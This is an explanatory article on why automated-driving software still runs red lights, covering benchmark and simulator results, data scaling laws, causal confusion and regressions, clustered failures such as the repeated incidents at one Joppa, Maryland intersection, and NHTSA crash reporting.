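Software identifies the colour of a lamp quite reliably once the lamp has been located. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) reports a test of a simple program that sorts bright pixels by hue, using 11,318 traffic lights already outlined in the images. The program agreed with human labels on 97.81 percent of the lights, and most of its errors involved yellow. In one part of the test, with 5,300 lights, it recognised 99.35 percent of the red ones, missing about one in 150.

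Working out what the lights permit is much harder. Zou and colleagues gave each system one front-camera image of a real intersection and scored whether it correctly output "stop" or "go" for going straight, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn. Their benchmark has 5,147 test images, and these results are for the part called Subset-A.

| System | "Stop" misread as "go" | "Go" misread as "stop" |
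|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' own model | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| TLD-READY, which uses the arrows on the lamps | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| TopoPoint, which works out the lane layout | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| One-Stage, which also works out the lane layout | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a general-purpose model with no training for the task | 1.3% | 48.8% |

The comparison may be unfair to the middle three, because Zou and colleagues had to convert those systems' outputs to fit a test they weren't built for. Nemotron's result shows that a system can avoid nearly all false "go" outputs by withholding "go" in about half the cases where it could go. Zou and colleagues' model was right 93.6 percent of the time, but overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the published rates imply that about three-quarters of the correct answers were "go".

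None of these percentages is a probability of running a red light. The systems worked from a single image, without a map or earlier frames, and the score includes turns the car was not going to make.

*Closed-loop* tests come closer to real driving because the software controls a simulated car, so its mistakes affect what happens next. Many researchers use Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, each about 150 metres long, in the CARLA simulator. The best model in *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) scored 95.2 out of 100 on those routes and finished 86.8 percent of them without any infraction.

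A model can earn a high driving score and still run red lights often. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), running a red light multiplies the score for that route by 0.70. If the model had finished every route but run one red light on each of the 13.2 percent of routes that weren't clean, it would still have scored 96.

In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) counted red-light violations separately when they ran two end-to-end models on 100 CARLA routes with roadworks, pedestrians stepping into the road and people hidden behind obstacles. One model, which they call LEAD, was a smaller version of Nguyen and colleagues' model and used cameras, laser scanners and radar. The other, SimLingo, used only cameras.

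| Conditions | LEAD: routes with a red-light violation | SimLingo: routes with a red-light violation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3 of 34 | 4 of 34 |
| Foggy dusk | 0 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| Stormy night | 0 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
| All | 3 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

Most of the violations happened in clear daylight, and Sahu and colleagues suggest that the models could detect the signals but failed to link them to stopping. That is plausible, but the numbers are small. If the weather made no difference, all three of LEAD's violations would still fall on clear days about 4 percent of the time. LEAD also got stuck on 13 of the 33 foggy routes and 11 of the 34 clear ones, so it may have reached fewer lights in fog.

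NAVSIM-v2, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, falls between recorded and closed-loop driving. It tests a planned path first on real recordings and then on artificial views from nearby positions. The network they improved initially scored 99.5 percent for traffic-light compliance on the recordings and 98.0 percent on the artificial views. Training on lights and signs raised these scores to 99.6 and 98.9 percent. The scores probably overstate how well the software handles red lights, since many scenes probably have no red light in front of the car. In an earlier version of the benchmark, about a third of scenes had no traffic light or sign.

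These simulator results don't show how often cars run red lights on real roads. Three violations in 100 routes can't be converted into failures per red light without knowing how many red lights the car met. Sahu and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult routes, and the models are research systems, not the software in Teslas or Waymo taxis.

These tests also make the software look better than it would on unfamiliar roads. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that training exposes models to Bench2Drive's test environments, and likens this to a Level 4 service confined to a known area. On long routes in one simulated town, Nguyen and colleagues' model scored 14.65 when its training included the town and 4.04 when it did not.

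The definition of a red-light violation can differ between training and testing. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports a manual check of 110 red-light violations that the CARLA simulator recorded against a policy trained in simulation. In about 84 percent of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. CARLA penalises a car that isn't fully inside the intersection by the time the light turns red, whereas the training had penalised only cars touching the stop line on red. Most of the 110 were therefore closer to a late crossing than to driving through an established red light. By contrast, recordings of 117 of the policy's stop-sign violations showed that it stopped only when another vehicle was approaching, although a stop sign requires a stop regardless of traffic.

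## Why does more training not remove these errors?

Training a car's software on more driving usually reduces errors such as running red lights, but each improvement takes more training than the last. Some errors also come from what the training rewards, so more of the same training doesn't remove them.

### The rising price of improvement

A network's error often falls as a power of the amount of training data. If *D* is the amount of data and *E* is the error, then

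*E* = *a* × *D*⁻ᶜ,

where *a* and *c* are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 to the power 1/*c* times as much data, and every further tenfold cut takes the same multiple again.

| Exponent *c* | Data needed for a tenfold cut | Data needed for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
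| 0.4 | About 320 times as much | 100,000 times as much |

Suppose *c* is 0.5 and a company has reached one failure in 1,000 red lights with 1,000 hours of driving. It would need 100,000 hours to reach one in 10,000, and 10 million to reach one in 100,000.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA measured this effect in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They trained a simple end-to-end network on amounts of driving data ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, and compared the position it predicted for the car three seconds ahead with where the human driver went. The last doubling of the data, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the average error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, which is less than 3 percent.

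The errors fitted a power law with a constant added:

*E* = *E*∞ + *a* × *D*⁻ᶜ.

The exponent was about 0.4, and *E*∞ is the error that would remain however much data the network got. Starting from 8,192 hours, Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent improvement 29,000 and a 5 percent improvement 273,000. Their fitted *E*∞ is about 93 percent of the error at 8,192 hours, so on this curve no amount of driving would produce a 7 percent improvement. They found that their fits tended to underestimate how much data a given improvement would need.

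That floor is specific to one network and one measure of error. When Naumann and colleagues roughly doubled the size of the part that processes images, the network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 percent less. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) trains a network to predict how the scene will develop as well as what the driver does, to learn more from each hour. Some of the remaining 0.9 metres of error is harmless, because nobody can predict exactly how firmly a driver will brake. A floor in this kind of error therefore doesn't imply a floor in the rate of running red lights.

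In a much larger study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Waymo trained 84 networks on examples from 447,000 hours of driving by its safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of history, including the positions of road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, and predicted how the road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The prediction error fell as a power of the computing used for training. The best use of ten times as much computing was to make the network about four times larger and train it on nearly three times as many examples.

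They then had the networks drive in simulated 30-second scenarios. The car failed a scenario if it caused a collision or got significantly further or less far than the human driver had. More training reduced the number of failures, which is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. But a power law with a constant again fitted best. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the constant comes mainly from limits of the study, such as overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene, but they don't rule out that some of it reflects real unpredictability in traffic. They also caution that they didn't vary the amount of computing enough to establish a power law for driving failures.

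Neither study shows how red-light errors change with more training. Waymo's networks received the state of each light from other software, so Waymo's study didn't test whether more training helps a network recognize that state. Its count of failures also doesn't list red-light errors separately.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's Full Self-Driving from 2017 to 2022, described the same slow progress in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2014, he had an essentially perfect ride in a Waymo car around Palo Alto and thought a product was close. He calls the work since then a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99 percent and then 99.9 percent, takes the same amount of work. He guesses that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

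Each additional nine can take the same amount of work even if it requires a constant multiple of the data, as a power law implies, provided companies get better at collecting and using data as they go. Karpathy's point about demonstrations holds either way. A car that fails at one red light in 100 has two nines of reliability and would still get through a drive with 20 red lights without a failure 82 percent of the time. Six nines means one failure in a million red lights.

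### Common lights, rare combinations

Red lights are among the most common things in driving data, but even a network trained on millions of them may have no example of a particular combination of dim lamp, sun angle and lane layout.

Waymo's 447,000 hours covered 5.6 million miles. At the invented rate of 0.5 red lights per mile, that is 2.8 million approaches. Suppose that one approach in 1,000 has a dim lamp, one in 100 has low sun behind it, and one in 100 has lanes that are easy to confuse. If these conditions are independent, all three occur together once in 10 million approaches, and the data would probably contain no example. A million cars making 6 billion approaches a year in total would meet the combination 600 times a year. There could also be many such combinations. With a thousand, each equally rare, a car would meet one on about one approach in 10,000.

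A network that has learned to handle dim lamps and low sun separately will often handle them together, which is presumably why most unusual approaches go well. But engineers can't tell beforehand which new combinations it will get wrong.

Critics of automated driving have long made this kind of argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (2023) that new situations will always arise, however much data a company collects. One of his examples was a driverless taxi that got stuck in wet concrete. He also acknowledged that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016.

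Many of the recorded basic errors happened at red lights in clear weather, a much more common situation than wet concrete. The argument covers those errors only if a scene can look ordinary to a person and still be unusual for the network, perhaps because of a reflection or a worn arrow on the road. That is plausible, but the public doesn't have the camera images needed to check it.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why rare cases are hard to learn even when the data contains them. A training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's numbers, and applies the average change. If only one example in a million contains a useful lesson and each batch holds 1,000 examples, about one batch in 1,000 will include a useful one. The ordinary examples contribute only noise for that lesson. Liu and Feng prove that the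 variance of the average is then at least a million times what it would be if the ordinary examples' contributions were set to zero.

The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing useful to training on average, and that they change the network's parameters as strongly as rare ones do. Liu and Feng say the second assumption is roughly true early in training. Later, ordinary approaches that the network already handles well produce only small corrections, so a rare failure should stand out more. The proof therefore probably overstates the difficulty for a mature system. Engineers can also show the network rare examples more often, but Liu and Feng report that existing rebalancing methods work for imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, whereas those in driving often exceed a million to one.

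As the software improves, it also produces fewer failures to learn from. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and its software runs a red light once every 100,000 miles. The company then has 100 failures a month to learn from. If the rate falls to one in 10 million miles, it has one failure a month, and collecting another 100 would take more than eight years.

A larger fleet collects the examples faster, but only if the company notices them. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's idea of a "shadow mode", which compares what the software would have done with what the human driver did, but they found no published details. Engineers can also simulate rare events, as long as the simulation is accurate. In an earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng write that the network needs examples of both crashes and near misses in which the car did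 the right thing.

Fixing failures one at a time runs into a related problem, which Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, model mathematically. They imagine *M* different situations that the software gets wrong. In each round a car meets one of them at random, and if it isn't fixed yet, the engineers fix it with probability *p*. The expected number of rounds needed to fix everything is

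(*M*/*p*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*).

With 1,000 situations and fixes that always work, this comes to about 7,500 rounds. The first 500 fixes take about 700 rounds, and the last one alone takes 1,000 on average, because the cars keep meeting situations the engineers have already dealt with. The real problem is harder than in this model because some situations are much rarer than others and a new fix can undo an earlier one.

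Chang and colleagues propose fixing whole groups of related situations before every situation in them has caused trouble. If the 1,000 situations fell into 50 equal groups, and each attempt to fix a group worked half the time, the expected total would drop to about 450 rounds. This large reduction would depend on engineers identifying groups that the network also treats as related. As an example of a missed group, they cite a driving system that crashed fatally into a parked fire truck in 2023 and failed at a stopped school bus in 2025. They argue that a fix for emergency and public service vehicles in general would have prevented the later failure. This is a guess, because their only evidence that the maker fixed the fire-truck problem is a lack of further reported crashes.

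### Learning the wrong cue

Imitation training rewards a network for doing what the driver did, regardless of why the driver did it. A driver stops because the light is red, but at the same time the brake lights of the car ahead come on and the neighbouring cars slow down. If these cues predict the driver's behaviour as well as the red light does, the network can learn to follow them instead. Researchers call this *causal confusion*.

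*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the classic example. The training images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when that light is on. This matches the recordings well, but when the network is driving, the light won't come on until the car is braking.

De Haan and colleagues identified the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their remedy was to train a network under many different assumptions about which inputs really cause the driver's actions, then try out the assumptions to find the right one. They tested it only in simplified settings where they had added the misleading cue themselves.

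*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a common form of causal confusion in which the network repeats its previous action. A network can learn to do this because repetition is usually correct. In all but one of the 450 frames of a 45-second wait at a red light, for example, the right action is the same as in the frame before. A network that always repeated itself would be right 99.8 percent of the time without using the color of the light. On the road, it might stay stopped when the light turned green or, if it had started to creep forward on red, keep creeping.

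Engineers can hide the misleading cue from the network, as Naumann and colleagues did by leaving the car's past movements out of the input. ChauffeurNet, an older imitation-trained system, had its past motion randomly removed from the input during training, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). But a network with no history can't use earlier frames to recognise that a single green-light reading was a mistake.

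More data reduces driving software's reliance on false cues but doesn't necessarily end it. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, removed some or all of the other cars from 10,000 recorded traffic scenes. With no other cars around, the software left the road more often and made less progress towards its destination, even though driving should have been easier. It had apparently come to depend on other traffic for reasons unrelated to avoiding it. The effect shrank with more training data. The scenes contained no traffic lights, so the test doesn't show that automated cars follow other cars through red lights, but it makes that kind of error more plausible.

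Jeon and colleagues also tested *reinforcement learning*, in which the software drives a simulated car and training rewards good outcomes. This should help with causal confusion, because acting on a misleading cue leads to bad outcomes. The reinforcement-learning driver collided much less often than the imitator and covered 99 percent of the distance to its goals, but like the imitator, it performed worse when the other cars disappeared.

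Jeon and colleagues trained a simple program to predict where nearby cars would go, using the network's internal numbers, to find out when each driver detected a dangerous car. In both drivers, a strong signal for the car they were about to hit appeared mainly in the last second before the collision. The researchers consider this too late to avoid the crash. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 metres in a second, roughly its stopping distance under emergency braking, so there is almost no margin.

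Reinforcement learning also teaches only what the reward measures. The simulation-trained policy that stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was coming had probably learned to avoid collisions rather than to obey the sign. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* describes a newer system, RAD, trained by reinforcement learning in 3D reconstructions of scenes, with specialised rewards meant to teach cause and effect. Realistic scenes may help a network recognise lights, but developers must still put the traffic rules into the reward.

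Imitation also suffers from *covariate shift*, in which small errors take the car into positions that the human driver never got into, so the network has no example of how to recover. Naumann and colleagues think this partly explains their simulator results. On two simulated highway routes, the distance their car covered before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre once the training data reached 256 hours, even though prediction kept improving. The network may also have few examples of what to do after stopping with the car's nose over the line at a red light, because careful drivers seldom stop there.

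Some newer systems use a language model that can explain driving decisions in words. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark, CausalDriveBench, on which accuracy in answering questions about causes was uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting the path. So neither a correct explanation nor a correct display guarantees that the car will stop.

Even a network that uses the right cues will copy bad habits. If the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, a network that also rolls through them matches the recordings better than one that stops. Companies can reduce this problem by choosing their drivers, as Waymo did by using safety drivers. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) instead adds the paths of other cars on the road to the training data, which supply varied driving even while the recording car is waiting at a red light. Baniodeh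 and colleagues estimate that ten miles of observing other road users are as useful as two or three miles of Waymo's own driving. Data from other traffic is easy to collect, but it includes drivers with the bad habits that choosing drivers is meant to exclude.

### Averages, wrong labels and regressions

Training usually minimises an average error, so a network can improve overall while getting worse at something uncommon. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8 percent of the driving was lane keeping and 5.2 percent was turning. With 8,192 hours of training, the average error was 0.88 metres in lane keeping and 1.73 metres in turns. If training minimised only this error, a 1 percent reduction in the lane-keeping error would outweigh an 8 percent increase in the turning error.

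Measuring error by distance also doesn't distinguish legal from illegal driving. If the software pulls away from a red light at 1 metre per second squared while the recorded driver waits, its path is wrong by 4.5 metres after three seconds. Predicting a speed 5 percent too low on a freeway at 30 metres per second gives the same error in the same time. The training penalises both equally. Engineers can give red-light errors more weight, but too much weight will make the car start stopping at green lights.

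Some training examples are labelled wrongly. Naumann and colleagues labelled manoeuvres automatically from map data and found that the rare discrepancies often came from peculiar or complex road layouts. They judged that these did not significantly affect their results, which is reasonable for an average over all driving. But complex layouts are where software is most likely to match a light to the wrong lane. Scattered labelling mistakes tend to cancel out, but the network learns the wrong rule from a mistake that recurs at one kind of intersection. Wrong labels also limit testing. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, engineers can't use the raw score to confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

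An update can also damage something that used to work, which software engineers call a *regression*. The same internal numbers in a network affect many behaviours, so changing them to correct one output alters others. Changing one piece of hand-written code can also affect another. The software release behind Waymo's school-bus recall is a documented example of a regression on public roads.

Regressions can stop progress even if updates at first fix more than they break. Suppose each update removes a share *f* of the current failure rate and adds *g* new failures per mile. The failure rate settles at *g*/*f*. If each update removes half of the existing failures but adds one new failure per 10 million miles, the rate will level off at one per 5 million miles. Companies can rerun old failures before each release, but this catches only known errors that return, not new ones. Chang and colleagues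 note that frequent retraining creates more opportunities for regressions, so a company that rushes out a patch for every error may be increasing *g*.

### Why not just forbid entering on red?

A hand-written rule such as "never enter an intersection on red" would stop a planner from ignoring a correct reading, but it would not help when the software has misread the light or matched it to the wrong lane. The real split between these causes is unknown, but if 70 percent of red-light violations came from misreading the signal and 30 percent from the planner, even a perfectly enforced rule would leave 70 percent of the violations.

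More elaborate versions of the rule have the same weakness. Engineers can use *formal methods* to prove mathematically that a program will never do certain things, but Liu and Feng point out that such proofs rest on assumptions about the car and its surroundings that are difficult to verify for rare events. A proof that the planner never crosses on red, for example, is of little use if it relies on the car identifying the light's colour correctly.

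"Never run a red light" is also too strong a rule. A police officer may wave traffic through, the signal may be stuck on red, or an ambulance may need the car to move out of its way. Most of the United States also allows drivers to turn right on red after stopping. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Each exception requires another judgement, such as whether the person in the road is a police officer, and a wrong judgement can send the car through a red light. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a wrong judgement of this kind, about whether a taxi was blocking a priority vehicle.

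The exceptions seem the lesser problem. A designer could leave most of them out and accept that a car will sometimes wait at a broken signal until a person helps. This would delay traffic, occasionally including an ambulance, but waiting is usually safer than driving into cross traffic. A driverless service could also require a remote assistant to approve any entry on red, although this can fail too, as it did when the assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer about the school bus.

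A hard rule is therefore worth having, even though it wouldn't prevent all of these errors. It would stop a car that had correctly identified its own red arrow but was about to start moving because the car beside it had moved.

### "Never zero" and "not yet low enough"

Errors do become rarer with more training. In Waymo's study, more training reduced simulated failures, and in Jeon and colleagues' tests, more data weakened the dependence on irrelevant cars. Better methods can also overcome a limit that more data alone would not, as a larger network did in Naumann and colleagues' study. None of the mechanisms above rules out a car that makes basic errors less often than any human driver.

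Still, the error rate will almost certainly never be exactly zero, because nobody can test a network on every possible image and the roads keep changing after training ends. Human drivers also make errors, such as running red lights, so a nonzero error rate is not by itself a reason to reject automated cars.

"Not yet low enough" is a different claim. It depends on how many cars are driving and how much harm each error does, and it can stop being true. The hypothetical fleet of a million cars that fail at one red light in a million would run 6,000 red lights a year, and a hundredfold improvement would reduce that to 60. None of these studies measured the exponent *c* for running red lights. The improvement would take 100 times as much data if *c* is 1, but 100,000 times as much if *c* is 0.4, in which case the company would do better to look for a different method.

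## Are the failures random, or would they happen again in the same place?

A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody corrects the fault. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that this is why newcomers to the field often ask why software reliability needs probabilities at all. A mechanical part can break under conditions it has survived many times before, but a program either has a fault that those conditions trigger or it doesn't. The same is normally true of a trained neural network. If a car runs a red light at one intersection, the next car with the same software might well run it too.

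### The intersection in Joppa

The best public evidence that failures recur in the same place comes from Joppa, Maryland. Before NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, it discussed the red-light reports with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police. Several of the incidents had happened at the same Joppa intersection, and NHTSA concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". It said it understood that Tesla had since acted to address the issue there.

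NHTSA didn't say how many incidents happened in Joppa, when they happened, which software versions were involved or what Tesla did about them. Tesla might have corrected a map, changed how the software matches lamps to lanes, or retrained the network on images of the intersection. A corrected map would help only in Joppa, while a better way of matching lamps to lanes could also help at similar intersections. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every change related to the alleged defect, the reason for it and any expected or actual reduction in errors, so a full answer should cover Joppa.

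Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. NHTSA had 25 red-light reports when it opened the investigation. Suppose they came from 25 separate incidents, and that Teslas used the software equally often at 100,000 intersections (an invented number). 25 incidents make 300 pairs, so the chance that any two would share an intersection is about 300 in 100,000, or 0.3 percent. Real traffic is uneven, which makes coincidences more likely, but even with only 10,000 intersections the chance would be about 3 percent. A better objection is that the Maryland authorities may have drawn NHTSA's attention to incidents that would have gone unnoticed in another state.

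A failure can be "repeatable" without happening to every car. If every Tesla using the software had run that light on every approach, there would presumably have been far more reports. The place was probably only part of the triggering condition, along with something like the angle of the sun, the lane or the timing of the signal.

### How a fixed flaw produces unpredictable failures

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the usual contrast between random and systematic failures very misleading. "Systematic" describes the deterministic way a fault causes a failure. But nobody knows when a program in use will next receive an input that triggers the fault, so the time of its next failure is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers don't know which untried inputs would cause a failure, because if they did, they could fix the fault.

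Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, express the same idea mathematically for automated cars. In their model, a car either fails in a fully specified scenario *x* or it doesn't. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Op*(*x*) be the share of all the scenarios the car meets that are of kind *x*. For a list of separate scenarios, the probability of failure is

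*p* = sum over all *x* of *I*(*x*) × *Op*(*x*).

There is no chance in *I*(*x*). All the chance comes from *Op*(*x*), the mix of driving conditions.

Suppose a car always fails at a dim red arrow with low sun behind it, conditions found in 3 of every 10 million approaches. It also always fails at one confusing lane layout in heavy rain, found in another 7 of every 10 million, and it never fails anywhere else. Then *p* is one in a million. Across a large fleet, the failures would happen at irregular times and in different cities, and an observer who saw only the totals could not distinguish them from chance.

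This probability holds only while the mix of conditions is stable. If low sun coincides with the evening commute in winter, making the first combination five times as common, *p* rises to 22 in 10 million even though the software is unchanged. Littlewood describes reliability estimates as sophisticated extrapolation, which works only if future use resembles past use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same product can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody can yet convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. For automated cars, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) concludes that any measured failure rate is only an approximation, because nobody fully knows how often the triggering conditions occur.

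The software, or at least its failure rate, must also stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that companies usually update their cars during road testing, although common statistical models assume a constant probability of failure per mile. It suggests that this assumption may still roughly hold for the whole car as the network changes, if safety systems that don't use machine learning catch most of the network's errors. This argument is weak for red lights, because a hand-written check usually can't catch a misread light.

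### One failure can make another more likely

A constant rate also requires that one approach doesn't affect the chance of failure on the next. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) call this kind of assumption "only approximate, at best" for a car's successive decisions. For example, a commuter's car meets nearly the same scene at the same light every evening.

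Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, tested two programs with known faults, written for an earlier experiment, that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When each input was completely random, failures occurred at a constant rate. When each input differed only slightly from the one before, as readings from a real reactor would, the average failure rate was very similar but the failures came in clusters. The chance that a run of successes lasted exactly *n* cycles fell roughly as *n* to the power −1.5, so a run of 10 cycles was about 30 times as likely as a run of 100.

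Bishop then mapped the inputs that triggered each of 30 faults. For every fault, these inputs formed continuous regions, so a program that had just failed was still close to inputs that would make it fail again. If a program's usual inputs lie near the edge of such a region, a small shift in conditions can greatly change the failure rate.

These programs were small and hand-written, and a neural network's failures may form more irregular regions. But glare or a confusing lane layout would affect many similar images in the same way, so failures in cars are likely to cluster somewhat too.

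### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose two fleets each run one red light in a million. In the first, the chance of running a red light is the same at every intersection. In the second, cars never run a red light at 99 percent of intersections, but they run one in 10,000 at the other 1 percent. If cars meet the same number of red lights at each intersection, the second fleet's average is also one in a million (0.01 × 0.0001).

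Now consider someone who meets a red light at one of the bad intersections every day.

| | Failures spread evenly | Failures at 1% of intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all approaches | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of failure per approach at this intersection | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected time between failures there for this person | About 2,700 years | About 27 years |
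| Chance of at least one failure there in ten years | 0.4% | 31% |

The risk at that intersection is 100 times higher in the second fleet. The person's total risk rises less, because they also drive elsewhere. If they meet 6,000 red lights a year, 365 of them at that intersection and the rest at good ones, they can expect about 0.037 failures a year instead of 0.006, about six times as many. People who never use a bad intersection have no risk of this failure.

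This dilution doesn't help people who live near the intersection. If the fleet's cars meet 1,000 red lights there a day, residents would see a car run the light about every ten days, compared with once every 1,000 days with the first fleet.

The second fleet's average is also less stable. If a road closure doubled the share of its driving that went through bad intersections, its failure rate would double, while the first fleet's would stay the same. But the second fleet is easier to improve, because its operator could eliminate the failures by finding the bad intersections and routing cars around them.

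An average failure rate is therefore not enough as a safety target. Burton suggests that requirements for a trained system can also restrict how its errors are distributed, for example by limiting consecutive errors or requiring errors to be spread equally across types of input. A company could also set a maximum failure rate for each intersection.

Real fleets probably fall somewhere between these two. Littlewood reproduces data from a 1984 study that sorted faults in large IBM software systems by how often each would cause a failure. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. By these figures, the 2 percent of faults that caused failures most often in one product accounted for about two-thirds of its failures. If driving software is similar, a few places like Joppa would appear in the reports repeatedly, and many others would appear once.

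### How to tell them apart

The simplest test is to look for failures that share a place, a time of day or a software version. NHTSA asked Tesla for the latitude and longitude, date, local time and driving software version of each incident. Failures at the same time of day might point to the sun as a cause, and failures that start with a software release point to a regression, as with Waymo's failures around school buses.

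A few failures can be enough to reveal a cluster but not to rule one out. Suppose the two fleets above drive among 10,000 equally busy intersections, 100 of them bad for the second fleet, and each fleet has had ten failures. At least two failures would share an intersection about 37 percent of the time in the second fleet but only 0.45 percent of the time in the first. A shared intersection is strong evidence of concentration, but the lack of one means little because even the second fleet would have none 63 percent of the time.

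With more failures, an analyst can compare how much the counts vary. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the variance of the counts (their average squared distance from the mean) should roughly equal the mean across equally busy intersections. Suppose each fleet has now had about 1,000 failures at those 10,000 intersections, so the mean is 0.1 failures per intersection.

| | Failures spread evenly | Failures at 1% of intersections |
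|---|---|---|
| Variance divided by mean | About 1 | About 11 |
| Intersections with two or more failures | About 47 | About 100 |
| Intersections with five or more failures | Almost certainly none | About 97 |

Busy intersections will have more failures even if the failure rate is the same everywhere, so with real data the analyst must first adjust for how many red lights the cars met at each one. NHTSA asked Tesla for the fleet's miles by month, but not for how often its cars passed through each intersection. Tesla's answers could show where failures happened, but NHTSA would need more data to calculate a rate for each place. Uneven reporting can also create a false cluster, for example if a local news story prompts more drivers to complain.

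Salako and Muhammad recommend much more detailed records. In principle, a company would log every decision with the software version, the sensor inputs and labels for the conditions. It could then calculate failure rates for narrow *slices* of driving, such as one software version approaching city traffic lights on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second. Salako and Muhammad show that counting failures without distinguishing their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use the counts cautiously. Their study concerns false alarms and missed dangers in a safety monitor, but records that omit the place could similarly hide the second fleet's problem.

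Engineers can also replay the logged scene by feeding the recorded sensor data back into the same software version. If the software makes the same mistake every time, that alone doesn't distinguish the two fleets, because a deterministic program would repeat its mistake in either one. The engineers also need to vary the brightness, the car's position and the timing, and replay other approaches to the same intersection. If most of these replays also fail, the next car is in danger there, but if only the exact original fails, the failure is unlikely to recur.

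A replay without an error doesn't prove that the failure was random. Littlewood notes that some software failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on things like what other programs were doing on the same computer. Also, once the simulated car acts differently from the real one, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have seen. Engineers must then model the scene and other drivers' reactions, and Salako and Muhammad caution that the result depends on the model.

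### When "random" is a safe description

Whether a failure counts as random depends on what the observer knows. Before anyone noticed the pattern in Joppa, a failure there was as unpredictable as one anywhere else. Afterwards, a driver approaching that light had a reason to be ready to brake, even though the software might not have changed.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work on BMW's first Level 3 system. It separates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from inherent variability, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge can reduce. Werling and colleagues say the two can be hard to tell apart but that this is not crucial, since probabilities can represent both. That is reasonable for estimating a fleet's total risk, but the distinction matters more when deciding what to do next, because investigating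 a cluster of failures can turn an unpredictable failure into one that engineers can prevent.

Forecasters can safely treat failures as random when predicting how many a large fleet will have, provided the software, the roads and the mix of conditions stay much the same. The fleet's average failure rate may be wrong for one intersection or one person's commute, and it may need adjusting for a new city.

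After a software change, Littlewood's conservative approach is to treat the program as new and count only its use since the change. Under this approach, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and is updated monthly would never have more than 10 million miles of evidence.

A repaired intersection like the one in Joppa also needs its own count. If its failure rate had been one in 10,000 and the repair had done nothing, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in the next 30,000 approaches to a red light. At 1,000 approaches a day, even that much evidence that the repair had worked would take a month to collect.

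## What do incident reports record, and what do they miss?

A car that runs a red light without causing a crash normally triggers no federal crash report. Most public records of basic errors come from companies, which must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and from owners and other witnesses, who can complain to NHTSA about any safety problem. Some states also collect reports, and some drivers log their own takeovers.

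### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies it names (106 in May 2026), which make driver assistance or automated driving systems or operate automated cars. Car owners, independent dealers and government agencies do not have to report.

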